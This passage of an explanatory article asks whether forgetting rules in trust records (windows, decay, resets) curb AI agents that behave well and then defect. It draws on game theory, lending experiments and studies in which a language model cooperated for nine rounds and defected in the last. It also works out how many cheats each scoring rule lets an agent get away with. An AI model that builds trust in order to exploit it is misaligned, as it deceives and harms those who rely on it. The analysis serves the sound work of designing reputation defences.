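# Can forgetting in trust records defend against AI systems that behave well and then defect?

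## What is a trust record, and what does it mean for one to forget?

A trust record is the stored history of an agent's conduct, or a score computed from that history, which others consult before they rely on the agent. Seller ratings on eBay and credit files are trust records. Engineers are now building similar records for AI agents, which are programs, usually running on a language model, that carry out tasks and increasingly hire and pay one another. With all such records, an agent can behave well until its record is good and then exploit the trust it has gained. One possible remedy is to make the record forget, so that older entries count for less or disappear.

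Suppose an AI agent does 1,000 jobs well and then cheats on every job. Customers hire it as long as its score, the share of good jobs on its record, is at least 90%, and every cheat is recorded immediately. If the score is a lifetime average, the agent can cheat 112 times, because 1,000 good jobs out of 1,111 is still 90.01% and only the 112th cheat lowers the score to 89.9%. If the score counts only the last 50 jobs, the agent can cheat six times, because five cheats leave the score at exactly 90% and the sixth lowers it to 88%. The limit is also six if every job stays on the record but loses 2% of its weight whenever a new one arrives. The score after k cheats is then very nearly 0.98^k, which is 0.904 for five cheats and 0.886 for six.

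The gap widens with experience. Under the lifetime average, an agent can cheat about once for every nine good jobs, so 10,000 good jobs would allow 1,112 cheats, while both forgetting rules would still allow six. This is the basic argument for forgetting, and it applies to repeated cheating. Forgetting does not prevent a single large theft, because the score changes only after the money has gone. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer grew suspicious and the sale fell through, but no way of averaging their past ratings would have given a warning.

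The example also assumes that customers notice every cheat immediately. If complaints arrive 20 jobs late, the agent gets 20 extra cheats under any of these rules, for a total of 132 or 26.

### Honest and strategic agents

The truster is the person, firm or other agent that decides whether to rely on the agent. An honest type, which economists call a commitment type, behaves well whatever the incentives. A strategic type behaves well only while it benefits from doing so. The two can leave identical records over the first 1,000 jobs, which makes late defection possible. In late defection, an agent behaves well until it has built up enough trust, then exploits that trust. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) simulate this pattern in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*. They call it "camouflage" and use agents that answer correctly a set number of times and wrongly from then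 on. Defection need not be final, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) warns of actors who build a reputation and exploit it in cycles.

How much a strategic agent cares about later income partly determines when it defects. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the agent puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff ten periods away counts for about 35% of the same payoff today if δ is 0.9, and about 90% if δ is 0.99. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds its model of AI agent markets on this comparison of present and later payoffs. In each period, the agent either keeps working for the business that its reputation will bring, or takes what it can at once and restarts from a worse position.

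An agent can also wipe out its old entries through an identity reset, in which it abandons a damaged identity and starts again, perhaps under a new name. From here on, "forgetting" refers only to a rule that the keeper of the record applies.

### Forms of forgetting

The simplest rule is a window, which counts only the last T entries or the last T days. Each entry counts in full until it drops out of the window, and then not at all.

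Exponential decay has no such edge, because it multiplies the weight of each old entry by a fixed fraction every period, so entries fade but never vanish outright. The half-life is the time it takes for an entry to count half as much as when it was made. At 0.98 per job, that is about 34 jobs. Systems differ in when they apply the decay. Jøsang and Ismail apply it each time a new rating arrives. *Dirichlet Reputation Systems* (Jøsang and Haller, 2007), which extends their method to ratings with more than two levels, applies it once per calendar period. Cairn, the rating system that Chard and colleagues built for AI agents and the tools they use, applies it according to elapsed time, with a half-life of three days.

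Whether a trust record decays by transactions or by time affects how an agent can escape a bad entry. If it decays by transactions, an idle agent keeps its score indefinitely, while a busy one can make a bad entry count for little by completing a few dozen trivial jobs in an afternoon. If it decays by time, extra jobs can still dilute the bad entry but don't make it fade faster. The agent can also simply wait for the entry to fade, though its good entries will fade too.

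A keeper can also give each entry its own expiry date. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes this for agents that advertise their skills to other agents. A claim of 91% reliability on some task would come with supporting evidence and a term of, say, thirty days, after which trusters discount the claim or check it again. Unlike a window, this lets entries have different lifetimes, so a test result could lapse within a month while a finding of fraud stayed for years.

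Good and bad conduct can also move a score at different speeds. *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) models organisations that cooperate and compete at once. In its model, trust grows at a rate of about 0.10 per period of cooperation and shrinks at about 0.30 per period of violation, and a separate memory of violations limits how far trust can recover. A bad entry may lower a score more when it arrives, or it may fade more slowly afterwards, and a system can have either feature without the other. Both effects can depend on elapsed time or on the number of transactions.

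The last form is a reset when the agent changes, and it follows neither clock. An AI agent's operator can replace the underlying model overnight without changing the agent's name or advertisement. Mittal proposes that a version change expire all earlier evidence and require new tests. Apple already has a weaker version of this for ordinary software. According to its help page for developers, *Reset an app summary rating*, a developer who releases a new version of an app may reset its summary rating. The product page then shows a notice of the reset until enough customers have rated the new version, and the written reviews stay up. The important difference is that Apple lets the developer decide, and a developer has reason to reset only when the ratings are bad.

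### The Beta score

Most of the systems that researchers have proposed for AI agents use some version of one formula, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002. It keeps two running totals, α for good evidence and β for bad, and the score is

α / (α + β).

Both totals start at 1, so a newcomer scores 0.5. These starting values also reduce the effect of the first few ratings, so one bad rating lowers a newcomer's score to 1/3 instead of 0. The score is the mean of a Beta distribution, the standard way to describe uncertainty about an unknown success rate after counting successes and failures.

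To add forgetting, choose a factor λ between 0 and 1. When a new entry arrives, shrink the part of each total that lies above the starting value, then add the new evidence:

α becomes 1 + λ(α − 1) + g, and β becomes 1 + λ(β − 1) + b,

where g is 1 and b is 0 for a good job, and the other way round for a bad one. With λ = 1 nothing fades. That is the version which *MiniRep* (2026), a study of how to weigh the agents in a debate, includes as one of its points of comparison.

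ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, give a short example with λ = 0.5. An agent does five good jobs. Without forgetting, α is 6 and β is 1, for a score of 0.86. With forgetting, α has only reached 2.94 and the score is 0.75. Then comes one bad job. Without forgetting, β rises to 2 and the score slips to 0.75. With forgetting, α shrinks to 1 + 0.5 × 1.94 = 1.97 while β rises to 2, and the score drops just below 0.5. A single failure has nearly cancelled five successes. A factor of 0.5 is far harsher than anything a market would want, but the mechanism at 0.98 is the same. (The starting values shift the opening example slightly. Under the Beta score the agent could cheat 111 times without forgetting and 5 times with it.)

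Decay also limits how much evidence a record can hold. If one entry arrives per period, the total weight of all entries, called the effective sample size, never exceeds 1/(1 − λ), which is 50 for λ = 0.98 and 10 for λ = 0.9. This is why a decay of 0.98 per job behaves much like a 50-job window. The limit also caps the score, so at λ = 0.9 even a flawless agent can never score above 11/12, or about 92%.

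Systems that all use exponential decay can still treat an inactive agent differently. Suppose α is 90 and β is 10, for a score of 0.9, and one half-life passes without any work. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that several agents maintain together, halves both totals, to 45 and 5, so the score stays at 0.9 but rests on less evidence. Cairn shrinks each total toward its starting value of 1, which gives 45.5 and 5.5 and a score of 0.89. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the decay to the score itself, which moves halfway to 0.5 every 30 days, so the same agent would score 0.7 after one month and 0.6 after two.

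They can differ this much because a record has both a level (how good the ratings are) and a depth (how much evidence supports them). Gatta and colleagues model the two separately. A perfect score over 50 jobs has the same level as a perfect score over 1,000 but much less depth. For high-stakes decisions, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* combines both into a cautious lower estimate called the Wilson bound. With no decay, this formula gives a flawless record 72% after 10 jobs, 93% after 50 and 99.6% after 1,000. If the record kept only the last 50 jobs, no agent could score above 93%, and a truster could no longer distinguish an agent with 1,000 flawless jobs from one that had done 50 small jobs last week.

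### What trusters want from a record

People use trust records for three purposes, and a forgetting rule can serve one of them while it harms another.

One purpose of forgetting is to tell honest agents from strategic ones. Jøsang and Ismail included it in the Beta score for a related but milder reason. An agent may change its behaviour over time, so that old ratings describe it poorly. ElSalamouny and colleagues accept that reason, but note that forgetting helps when an agent switches between states and only throws away good data when the agent succeeds at a fixed rate. In their model, the switches happen at random, with fixed probabilities. A strategic agent chooses when to defect, and until then its record matches an honest agent's entry for entry, so no reweighting of past conduct can tell them apart. Mittal lists other tools for sorting agents, including test tasks whose answers the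 truster already knows. These work well against incompetent and overconfident agents, which worry Mittal most, but a capable agent that is waiting to defect will pass them.

Deterrence is a separate purpose, and it requires that the business an agent loses through a lower score be worth more to it than the gain from cheating. Forgetting makes the score fall sooner, but the entries that hold it down also fade sooner. How long the punishment lasts can depend on whether the window counts jobs or days. In the earlier example, the agent's sixth cheat took it to 88% under the 50-job window. If no customer will hire below 90%, the agent gets no new jobs, so the window never moves and the exclusion is permanent. If the window counted days instead, the agent could sit idle until enough of the cheats dropped out, then go back to work.

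The remaining purpose is to limit the damage once defection has begun. The fall from 112 cheats to 6 is a real gain of this kind, but it is not evidence of deterrence, because an agent that profits from six cheats and then takes a new name has lost little. The damage also depends on how much customers put at risk in each job. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, that amount grows with both the level and the depth of the record, so an agent with a good history can steal more at once. Forgetting can lower that amount only indirectly, by keeping every record shallow, and honest agents then lose business too.

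## Why would a system behave well for a long time and then defect?

A strategic agent passes up a gain every time it does a job well. The usual explanation is that good conduct brings later business, but in 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten used a game about a chain store to show that this explanation has a problem when everyone knows which job will be the last. Four years later, other economists published a solution that explains why an agent would behave well for nearly the whole game and cheat near the end. It also implies that most of a long clean record contains no information about whether the agent is honest, which limits what forgetting can achieve.

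### The chain-store paradox

A chain store has branches in several towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both firms. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) assigns payoffs to these outcomes. The chain earns more than 1 if the rival stays out, 0 if it shares the market and −1 if it fights. The rival earns 0 if it stays out, an amount b between 0 and 1 if the chain shares, and b − 1, which is a loss, if the chain fights. Each rival knows what happened in the earlier towns.

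By Selten's argument, the chain never fights, even though intuitively it should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest. The argument starts from the last town, where no rivals remain to be scared, so fighting only costs money. The chain will share the market there, and the rival, who can work this out, will enter. In the second-last town, a price war would be worth its cost only if it changed what happens in the last town, and it can't. So the chain shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town, however many there are.

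*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), the companion paper to Kreps and Wilson's, points out how strange this conclusion is. Even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next rival would still expect it to share the market. Past conduct doesn't affect this expectation because everyone is already certain what the chain wants.

The argument also applies to an AI agent that will do exactly 1,000 jobs and that everyone knows to be strategic. It will cheat on job 1,000, so nobody will give it that job. It then has no future work to lose by cheating on job 999, so it will cheat there too, and so on back to the first job. Such an agent never gets to build a record, so it cannot defect late.

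Kreps and Wilson escaped the paradox by having the rivals believe there is a small probability that the chain prefers a price war to sharing. A chain that dislikes price wars may then fight anyway, so that rivals mistake it for one that likes them. In Milgrom and Roberts's version, the rivals think it just possible that the chain follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. In both versions, past conduct becomes evidence about future conduct. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that the same effect can arise even if every rival knows exactly what the chain wants, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it too.

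### The same game as a problem of trust

The same game can describe trust, with trusters in place of the rivals and an agent in place of the chain. In each round a truster decides whether to rely on the agent, and if it does, the agent either behaves well or cheats. A strategic agent earns something from doing the job well and more from cheating. Every truster sees the agent's full record. Suppose 10% of agents are honest, and a truster will rely on an agent only if the chance that it will behave well is at least 50%.

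Rivals stay away from a chain they fear, so it rarely has to fight and its record stays nearly empty. But a trusted agent builds up a long record because it has to act in every round.

As in Selten's argument, the calculation starts with the last round. A strategic agent will certainly cheat in that round, so the last truster will rely on the agent only if the agent is at least 50% likely to be honest.

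With two rounds left, the required belief falls to 25%. Suppose 25 of 100 agents are honest and the other 75 are strategic. If all 75 behaved well in this round, the last truster would still put the chance of honesty at 25% and refuse, so they would have passed up a theft for no benefit. If all 75 cheated, good conduct would prove honesty, so any one of them could do better by behaving well now and cheating in the last round. The only stable outcome is for 25 of the 75 to behave well. Then 50 of the 100 agents behave well in this round, which is just enough for the current truster. Half of those 50 are honest, which is just enough for the last truster.

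Repeating this step halves the required belief each time. It is 12.5% with three rounds left and 6.25% with four. With n rounds left, counting the current one, it is 0.5^n. (Kreps and Wilson's general formula is b^n, where b corresponds to the chance of good conduct that the truster needs.)

A belief of 10% lies between the thresholds for three and four rounds. With five or more rounds left, a strategic agent is certain to behave well, because a belief of 10% will still be enough to win the next job. With four rounds left, 10% will not be enough, because the next truster requires 12.5%. Good behavior must then raise the belief, which it can do only if some strategic agents cheat. The table shows what happens to 100 agents, 10 of them honest, if trusters keep hiring every agent that has not yet cheated.

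| Rounds left | Belief that an agent with a clean record is honest | Strategic agents with a clean record | Number that cheat in this round | Chance of good conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 90 | 20 (22%) | 80% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70 | 40 (57%) | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 30 | 20 (67%) | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 10 (100%) | 50% |

The trusters in the last three rounds have no reason to prefer hiring to refusing, and they sometimes refuse. This risk makes a strategic agent willing to cheat early instead of always waiting one more round. A refusal at this stage is final, because the belief stops rising while the threshold keeps doubling.

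Nothing in the table depends on how many rounds have already passed. A strategic agent behaves well for the first six rounds of a 10-round game and for the first 996 rounds of a 1,000-round game. In both games, it then has a 22% chance of cheating in the first of the four remaining rounds. A much smaller share of honest agents makes little difference. If one agent in 1,000 is honest, cheating begins with ten rounds left, and the chance of cheating in the first of them is about 49%. Stricter trusters make more difference. If they need a 90% chance of good conduct and 10% of agents are honest, cheating begins with 22 rounds left.

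The agent will delay defection only if it is patient enough. Suppose it gains g from a good job and c from a theft, and values gains in the next round at a fraction δ of gains now. Doing a good job now and cheating in the next round is at least as good as cheating now if g + δc ≥ c, which means δ ≥ 1 − g/c. If a theft is worth twice as much as a good job, δ must be at least 0.5. A less patient agent cheats the first truster it meets and so exposes itself early. Kreps and Wilson find the same for their chain store, which gives in at the first challenge if it discounts the future heavily enough.

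### What a clean record reveals about the agent

In Kreps and Wilson's model, honest and strategic agents do exactly the same thing until four rounds remain. A truster who has watched 996 good jobs should therefore still think that the agent has a 10% chance of being honest, just as at the start. Kreps and Wilson did not study forgetting, but their model implies that deleting 990 of those jobs from the record would not change this belief, because the deleted entries held no information about the agent's type.

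The Beta score, by contrast, stands at 99.9% after 996 good jobs without forgetting, and at 98% if old entries lose 2% of their weight with each new job. The correct forecast for the next job is 80%. A much faster decay could hold the score down to 80%, but it would also have held it there through hundreds of earlier rounds in which the correct forecast was 100%. The correct forecast drops because the end of the game is approaching, and no entry in the record reflects that.

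In this model, forgetting good conduct does not deter anyone. A strategic agent starts cheating in the same round and with the same probability, and honest agents lose nothing. The good entries that carry information come from the last few rounds, when the belief climbs from 10% to 50%. Because these are the newest entries, even a window of three jobs would keep them.

Bad entries are informative because an honest agent never cheats. A single observed cheat reduces the belief that the agent is honest to zero, and Kreps and Wilson assume that it stays there whatever the agent does afterwards. The resulting loss of all later business is the only punishment in the model. If the record deleted each cheat before the next truster looked at it, a strategic agent could cheat in every round and still appear to have a 10% chance of being honest. Trusters who knew about the rule would expect good conduct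 only from that 10%, so they would hire nobody. An ordinary window or decay factor applies to good and bad entries alike, so in this model it discards many good entries that are worthless as evidence, along with the bad entries that are the only deterrent to cheating.

### How people behave

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with paid subjects in a lending game. A borrower faced eight lenders in turn. Each lender could see the earlier outcomes and chose whether to lend. If the lender made a loan, the borrower then repaid or defaulted. A lender earned 40 if the borrower repaid, lost 100 if the borrower defaulted, and earned 10 by not lending. An ordinary borrower earned 60 from repaying, 150 from defaulting and 10 without a loan. Some borrowers instead earned 0 from defaulting, which made them honest types in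 practice. Lenders knew the share of such borrowers but could not tell which ones they were.

With these payoffs, a lender needs a repayment chance of at least 11/14, or about 79%, to make a loan. If one borrower in three is honest, then under the formula ordinary borrowers always repay in the first three rounds. They then default on 19% of loans in round four, 35% in round five, 42% in round six, 56% in round seven and 100% in round eight.

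Actual play roughly followed this pattern. Borrowers rarely defaulted in the early rounds and usually defaulted in rounds seven and eight if anyone still lent to them. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, notes that the default rate rose almost steadily from round to round but stayed below the prediction. Subjects played the eight-round sequence many times, and the pattern became clearer with practice. Lenders in particular learned to lend freely at the start and seldom in the last two rounds.

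To explain the missing defaults, Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders arrived already believing some ordinary borrowers would repay regardless. They put this "homemade" prior at 17%. In the sessions where a third of the borrowers were honest, it raises the starting belief from 33% to about 44% and moves the predicted start of default from round four to round five. They found nearly the same prior in sessions where 10% of borrowers were honest, and again in sessions with no honest types, where Selten's argument would have ruled out lending altogether.

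The agreement is striking, but Schmidt points out that each estimate rests on a single round, the first one with substantial default. When he fitted several versions of the theory to all the rounds, the size of the adjustment differed between experimental designs. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, raised a more serious problem. They obtained similar results to Camerer and Weigelt with the same payoffs, then reduced what borrowers gained by defaulting. In theory, borrowers should default as often as before, because their default rate has to keep lenders indifferent between lending and not lending, and the lenders' payoffs had not changed. Lenders should lend less often, because it now takes less lending to keep borrowers indifferent. Both predictions failed. The theory therefore gets the timing of defection roughly right but does not reliably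 predict how people respond when the reward for defaulting changes.

Camerer and Weigelt's subjects may have behaved as they did without reasoning about types. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, explain the data with lenders who simply learn from the results of past lending. Most borrowers, an estimated 89%, look further ahead and repay early on to teach the lenders to lend. This account correctly predicted 75.8% of the choices in data set aside for testing, compared with 72.3% for a version of the equilibrium theory that allows for mistakes.

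In this account, lenders also learn from other borrowers. A lender in round five gives a lot of weight to what happened in round five of earlier sequences. If trusters learn this way, forgetting has a drawback that is absent from Kreps and Wilson's model. One agent's years of good conduct may reveal nothing about its type, but the completed histories of other agents show that defection clusters near the end. If those histories were deleted, trusters would have to learn this again by suffering new defections.

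### How language models behave

Researchers have mostly tested language models in cooperation games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players choose at the same time, and each does better in any single round by defecting. If both players know which round is last, Selten's reasoning predicts that they will defect in every round. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues analysed this game alongside the chain-store papers.

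*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) is the largest of these tests, covering 25 language models and 7,668 ten-round sequences. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round, more than 54% of the time in every round up to the ninth, and never in the tenth. At the same point, the written reasoning of the Gemini 3 models changed from frequent use of "trust" and "reputation" to words such as "strategic" and "defect". Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 99 to 100% of the time in the first round and about 56% of the time in the last, compared with the 10 to 20% typical of human subjects in the last round. Some other models defected regardless of the round or what the opponent had done.

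Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour is a plain case of late defection, but its timing differs from Kreps and Wilson's prediction. In their model, cheating spreads over several rounds because an agent that waits for the last round risks the other player refusing to take part before then. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation collapsed all at once. Waiting is less risky in a prisoner's dilemma, because the other player cannot refuse to take part.

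Smaller language models do not seem to look ahead in this way. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tests language models of up to 32 billion parameters in a game where players contribute tokens. The largest model contributed more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a fixed end. But when the instructions identified the final round, it kept contributing its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. It had apparently learned that fixed-length games call for less cooperation, without working backwards from the last round.

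Knowing when the game will end seems to matter for the more capable systems. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game lasted 15 rounds, but the players saw only the number of the current round. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. This is consistent with the collapse in round ten of the ten-round games depending on players knowing that it is the last, although the comparison is not controlled because the language models and instructions also differ.

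Systems respond differently even to a stated horizon. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a tournament in which each round had a 75% chance of being the last. The horizon was mentioned in 146 of 148 explanations Gemini gave for its moves, and in 3 of 10 from OpenAI's model. One of the OpenAI model's explanations mentioned the 75% chance but still favored cooperating, to try to build trust for later rounds.

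These experiments show that at least one widely used language model can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, even though the experimenters hadn't trained it to deceive. They don't establish how often an agent would do this in paid work, because the players knew the rules and payoffs of a short abstract game and had no trust record that third parties could consult.

### What the model takes for granted

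Kreps and Wilson's result depends on a known last round. A working AI agent may have one if its operator has announced when it will be retired, but most agents don't know which job will be their last. A strategic agent that doesn't know can't reason back from the last round, so it may keep behaving well as long as future business is worth more to it than cheating.

The stakes are also the same in every round, so only the number of remaining rounds matters. If one job offered a much larger reward than the rest, a strategic agent might defect on that job even with many rounds left.

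The choice of types also matters. The example allows only two types, and trusters know what share of agents are honest. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any outcome by choosing which small doubt to include, and they saw nothing in game theory to guide that choice. Nobody has a well-founded figure for AI agents to replace the example's 10%.

The last assumption, that trusters observe all conduct perfectly, matters most for forgetting. Schmidt drops it by letting chance decide some moves, so that an honest borrower's payment may get lost in the post. One failure then no longer proves that an agent is strategic, and how much it matters depends on what came before. Suppose chance decides one move in ten, with good and bad results equally likely, and a strategic agent intends to behave well half the time. An honest agent then fails 5% of the time. A truster who was 90%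 sure that the agent was honest should be 47% sure after one failure, while a truster who was only 10% sure should be about 1% sure.

Errors also change what strategic agents do before the endgame. If trusters expected honest and strategic agents alike to try their best in every early round, they would attribute each failure to chance, and a strategic agent could cheat without consequences. Strategic agents must therefore cheat at least occasionally in the early rounds. Schmidt proves this for the second-last round, and the same reasoning applies to earlier ones. Because of this cheating, strategic agents have slightly worse records on average than honest agents. So old good conduct contains some information about an agent's type, and deleting it leaves an honest agent with less protection when a job goes wrong by accident.

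## Does it help if trusters see only recent conduct?

Economists have also studied games with no known last round, unlike Kreps and Wilson's. These games are closer to the situation of most AI agents, but the results conflict on whether limiting trusters' memory helps. In some models, a strategic agent with a complete record eventually uses up its reputation, and hiding part of the record prevents this. In others, a short record leads to endless cycles in which the agent cheats and then rebuilds its reputation. The outcome depends largely on whether trusters can see the order of past actions and whether the temptation to cheat grows or shrinks as trust rises.

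### A complete record

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) covers the benchmark case, in which a long-lived agent meets a new truster in every round and each truster sees everything the agent has done. A small share of agents are honest. Fudenberg and Levine show that in every equilibrium, a patient strategic agent earns at least roughly what it would earn if everyone knew it was honest.

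They prove this by asking what the agent would get if it behaved well in every round. Suppose 10% of agents are honest and a truster wants at least a 50% chance of good conduct. A truster who refuses must think good conduct is less than 50% likely. If the agent behaves well anyway, the belief that it is honest at least doubles, because every honest agent would have behaved well, but fewer than half of all agents with the same record would have. The belief rises from 10% to at least 20%, then 40%, then 80%, so at most three trusters refuse. If one agent in 1,000 is honest, the limit is nine refusals. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) restates the general limit as log π / log γ, where π is the share of honest agents and γ is the chance of good conduct that trusters require.

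For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, three rounds account for about 3% of the total weight on its payoffs. Constant good conduct therefore reduces its total payoff only slightly, and its equilibrium strategy must give it at least as high a payoff as constant good conduct would.

The proof requires later trusters to see how the agent behaved even when the current one didn't trust it. In the standard example, a wary customer places a small order instead of a large one, and everyone still learns about the quality. If a wary customer places no order, the belief stays at 10% and the agent can't raise it. A market where customers hire AI agents looks more like this second case, unless the platform gives newcomers small jobs or tests.

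The benchmark is also only a floor on the agent's payoff. An agent that can do better by cheating occasionally will cheat.

### How luck wears out a reputation

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) model trusters who see the complete public record. Luck affects results, so an honest agent sometimes fails and one that cheats sometimes appears to succeed. The paper shows that trusters' belief that any strategic agent is honest eventually falls towards zero.

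If trusters update correctly, the expected change in their belief that an agent is honest is always zero. Because that belief also stays between 0 and 1, it must settle down in the long run. Suppose it settles at 90% for some strategic agent. New results must then have stopped helping trusters tell this agent from an honest one, which can happen only if they expect strategic agents to behave well almost all the time.

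But in that case, as in Schmidt's model, trusters will blame a bad result on luck. If the truster in the earlier example expects strategic agents to cheat 1% of the time instead of half the time, one failure lowers her belief from 90% to 88% instead of to 47%, and she continues to trust the agent. The agent can read the same public record, so it knows that cheating will barely reduce trust in it, and it cheats. Its results then become worse than an honest agent's, and the belief starts moving again. For the same reason, the belief can't settle at any other level between 0 and 100%. Trusters who update correctly can't become certain that a strategic agent is honest, so the belief can settle only at zero.

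This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine, whose floor applies to payoffs counted from the start of the game. A very patient agent can keep its reputation for a long time, and those rounds account for most of its total payoff. The reputation doesn't protect trusters who arrive after it ends. The agent may still treat them well to keep their business, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

Part of the problem is that a long favourable record makes trusters slow to react to bad news. *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) addresses this with a central system that sees every result but shows trusters only the agent's current rating, from a finite list. Ekmekci shows that a suitable system has an equilibrium in which the agent expects almost the payoff of a known honest agent after any history, however long.

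Ratings can keep a truster's belief that an agent is honest from falling to zero, because each rating always covers a mixture of honest and strategic agents. Suppose 10% of agents are honest, and that honest agents spend 95% of their time at the top rating while strategic agents spend 90% of theirs there. A truster who sees the top rating should put the chance that the agent is honest at 10.5%, whether the system has run for one year or a hundred. The agent can still lose its rating after a bad result.

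Unlike a window of recent results, Ekmekci's system lets an old result affect today's rating through the ratings that came in between. The designer also has to choose carefully when ratings rise and fall. The proof shows only that a good equilibrium exists, and the same system may also have one in which trusters expect cheating and agents cheat. Ekmekci also finds that hiding information cannot raise the attainable payoffs unless honest agents are possible.

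### Reputation bubbles

*Limited Records and Reputation* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2009) studies a true window, in which trusters see only the agent's last K actions, in order. Luck plays no role, so a single visible cheat proves that an agent is strategic. Trusters still go back to trusting such an agent, and they trust it more as the cheat recedes into the past. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a "reputation bubble" in the 2014 version of their paper.

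In an example with invented numbers, the window covers three jobs and 10% of agents are honest. Each customer gives the agent a share of their business equal to the chance that it will behave well. For the same amount of business, cheating earns twice as much as good work. The agent is very patient, and the market has been running for a long time.

| What the customer sees | Share of business given | Chance that a strategic agent behaves well |
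|---|---|---|
| A cheat on the last job | 34% | 34% |
| A cheat two jobs ago | 51% | 51% |
| A cheat three jobs ago | 59% | 59% |
| Three good jobs | 64% | 0% |

A cycle starts when a strategic agent with three good jobs cheats. The next customer knows the agent is strategic but still gives it 34% of the business, because about a third of strategic agents in this position begin to rebuild their records. If the agent does a good job, the following customer gives it 51%, and the one after that 59%. Cheating at any of these stages pays more immediately but sends the agent back to the first row. The extra business at later stages is just enough to make waiting equally attractive.

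Customers in the middle of the cycle know that the agent cheats and adjust their orders. After the agent's third good job, the record of its cheating drops out of the window, so the next customer cannot tell it from an honest agent. That customer gives it 64% of the business, and the agent cheats again.

Strategic agents cheat in 62% of all rounds in this example. A ten-job window reduces that to about 39% and raises the chance that an agent with a clean record is honest from 64% to 84%. A longer memory helps here because an agent has to behave well for longer before it can pass as honest. This agrees with Liu and Skrzypacz's general result that a patient agent is guaranteed nearly the payoff it would get if it were known to be honest only if the window is long enough. They also show that their guarantee holds at any point in the game, whereas Fudenberg and Levine's holds only at the start.

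### Counts without the order

*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about length. Trusters again see only the last K rounds, but they see how many times the agent took each action and not the order. They also don't know how long the agent has been active.

In Pei's example, a seller of customised goods either tailors them to the order or ships standard ones, and the buyer either keeps the whole order or returns part of it. In the table, the seller's payoff comes first.

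| | Buyer keeps the order (trust) | Buyer returns part of it (no trust) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller customises (good conduct) | 1 − c, 1 | −c, x |
| Seller ships standard goods (cheating) | 1, −x | v, 0 |

Customising costs the seller c. Returned standard goods are worth v more to the seller than returned customised goods because they are easier to resell, where 0 < v < 1 − c. The buyer keeps the order if the chance of customised goods is at least x. Cheating gains the seller c when the buyer trusts it and c + v when the buyer does not, so a trusted agent gives up less by behaving well.

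Pei proves that a patient agent can secure nearly 1 − c, the payoff of a known honest agent, even if trusters see only one past round. But the agent behaves well in almost every round of every equilibrium if and only if K, the number of past rounds trusters see, is below a cutoff. In this game the cutoff is 1/(1 − x), rounded up, where x is the minimum chance of good conduct that trusters require. If they require 50%, the cutoff is 2, so K must be 1. If they require 90%, K can be at most 9, and at 98% it can be at most 49.

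With a complete record, by contrast, the agent's behaviour can vary widely. Pei cites earlier work with Yingkai Li in which the share of rounds with good conduct can be as low as x(1 − c − v)/(1 − xc − v). If c is 0.2 and v is 0.3, the minimum is 42% for buyers who require a 50% chance of good conduct and 87% for buyers who require 90%.

A long window fails because trusters have too little reason to hold back after seeing one lapse among many good actions. Suppose buyers order only when they think the seller is at least 90% likely to act well, the window covers 50 rounds, and they believe that strategic sellers cheat once every 50 rounds. A buyer who sees 49 good actions and one bad one knows that the seller is strategic. But she can't see when it cheated, so she puts the chance that it will cheat now at about 1/50, or 2%. She still orders, the seller loses no business by cheating, and the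 buyers' belief about how often strategic sellers cheat proves correct.

With a five-round window, the corresponding chance would be 1/5, more than the 10% she will tolerate, so she returns part of the order. Cheating once every five rounds then earns a seller less than never cheating, so the belief that sellers do it cannot be correct.

Lengthening the window lets more buyers see each cheat, which should help to deter cheating, but Pei shows that it doesn't help if none of those buyers wants to act on what they see. With a 50-round window, the seller could cheat five times in every 50 rounds, because 10% is the most the buyers will tolerate. The share of rounds in which the seller can cheat doesn't rise steadily with the window's length. At 19 rounds, this kind of pattern allows only one cheat per window, or 5.3%, because two would be 10.5%. As the window grows very long, the limit approaches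 10%.

#### Why the agent doesn't cheat and rebuild

Pei compares two situations to show that a short window does not lead to the cycles that Liu and Skrzypacz found. In the first, every action in the window is good. In the second, the only bad action is the oldest, which is about to drop out. In both, behaving well now produces a clean record, and cheating produces a record with one new bad action. The future consequences are the same, so the agent can have a reason to choose differently in the two situations only if its immediate payoffs differ.

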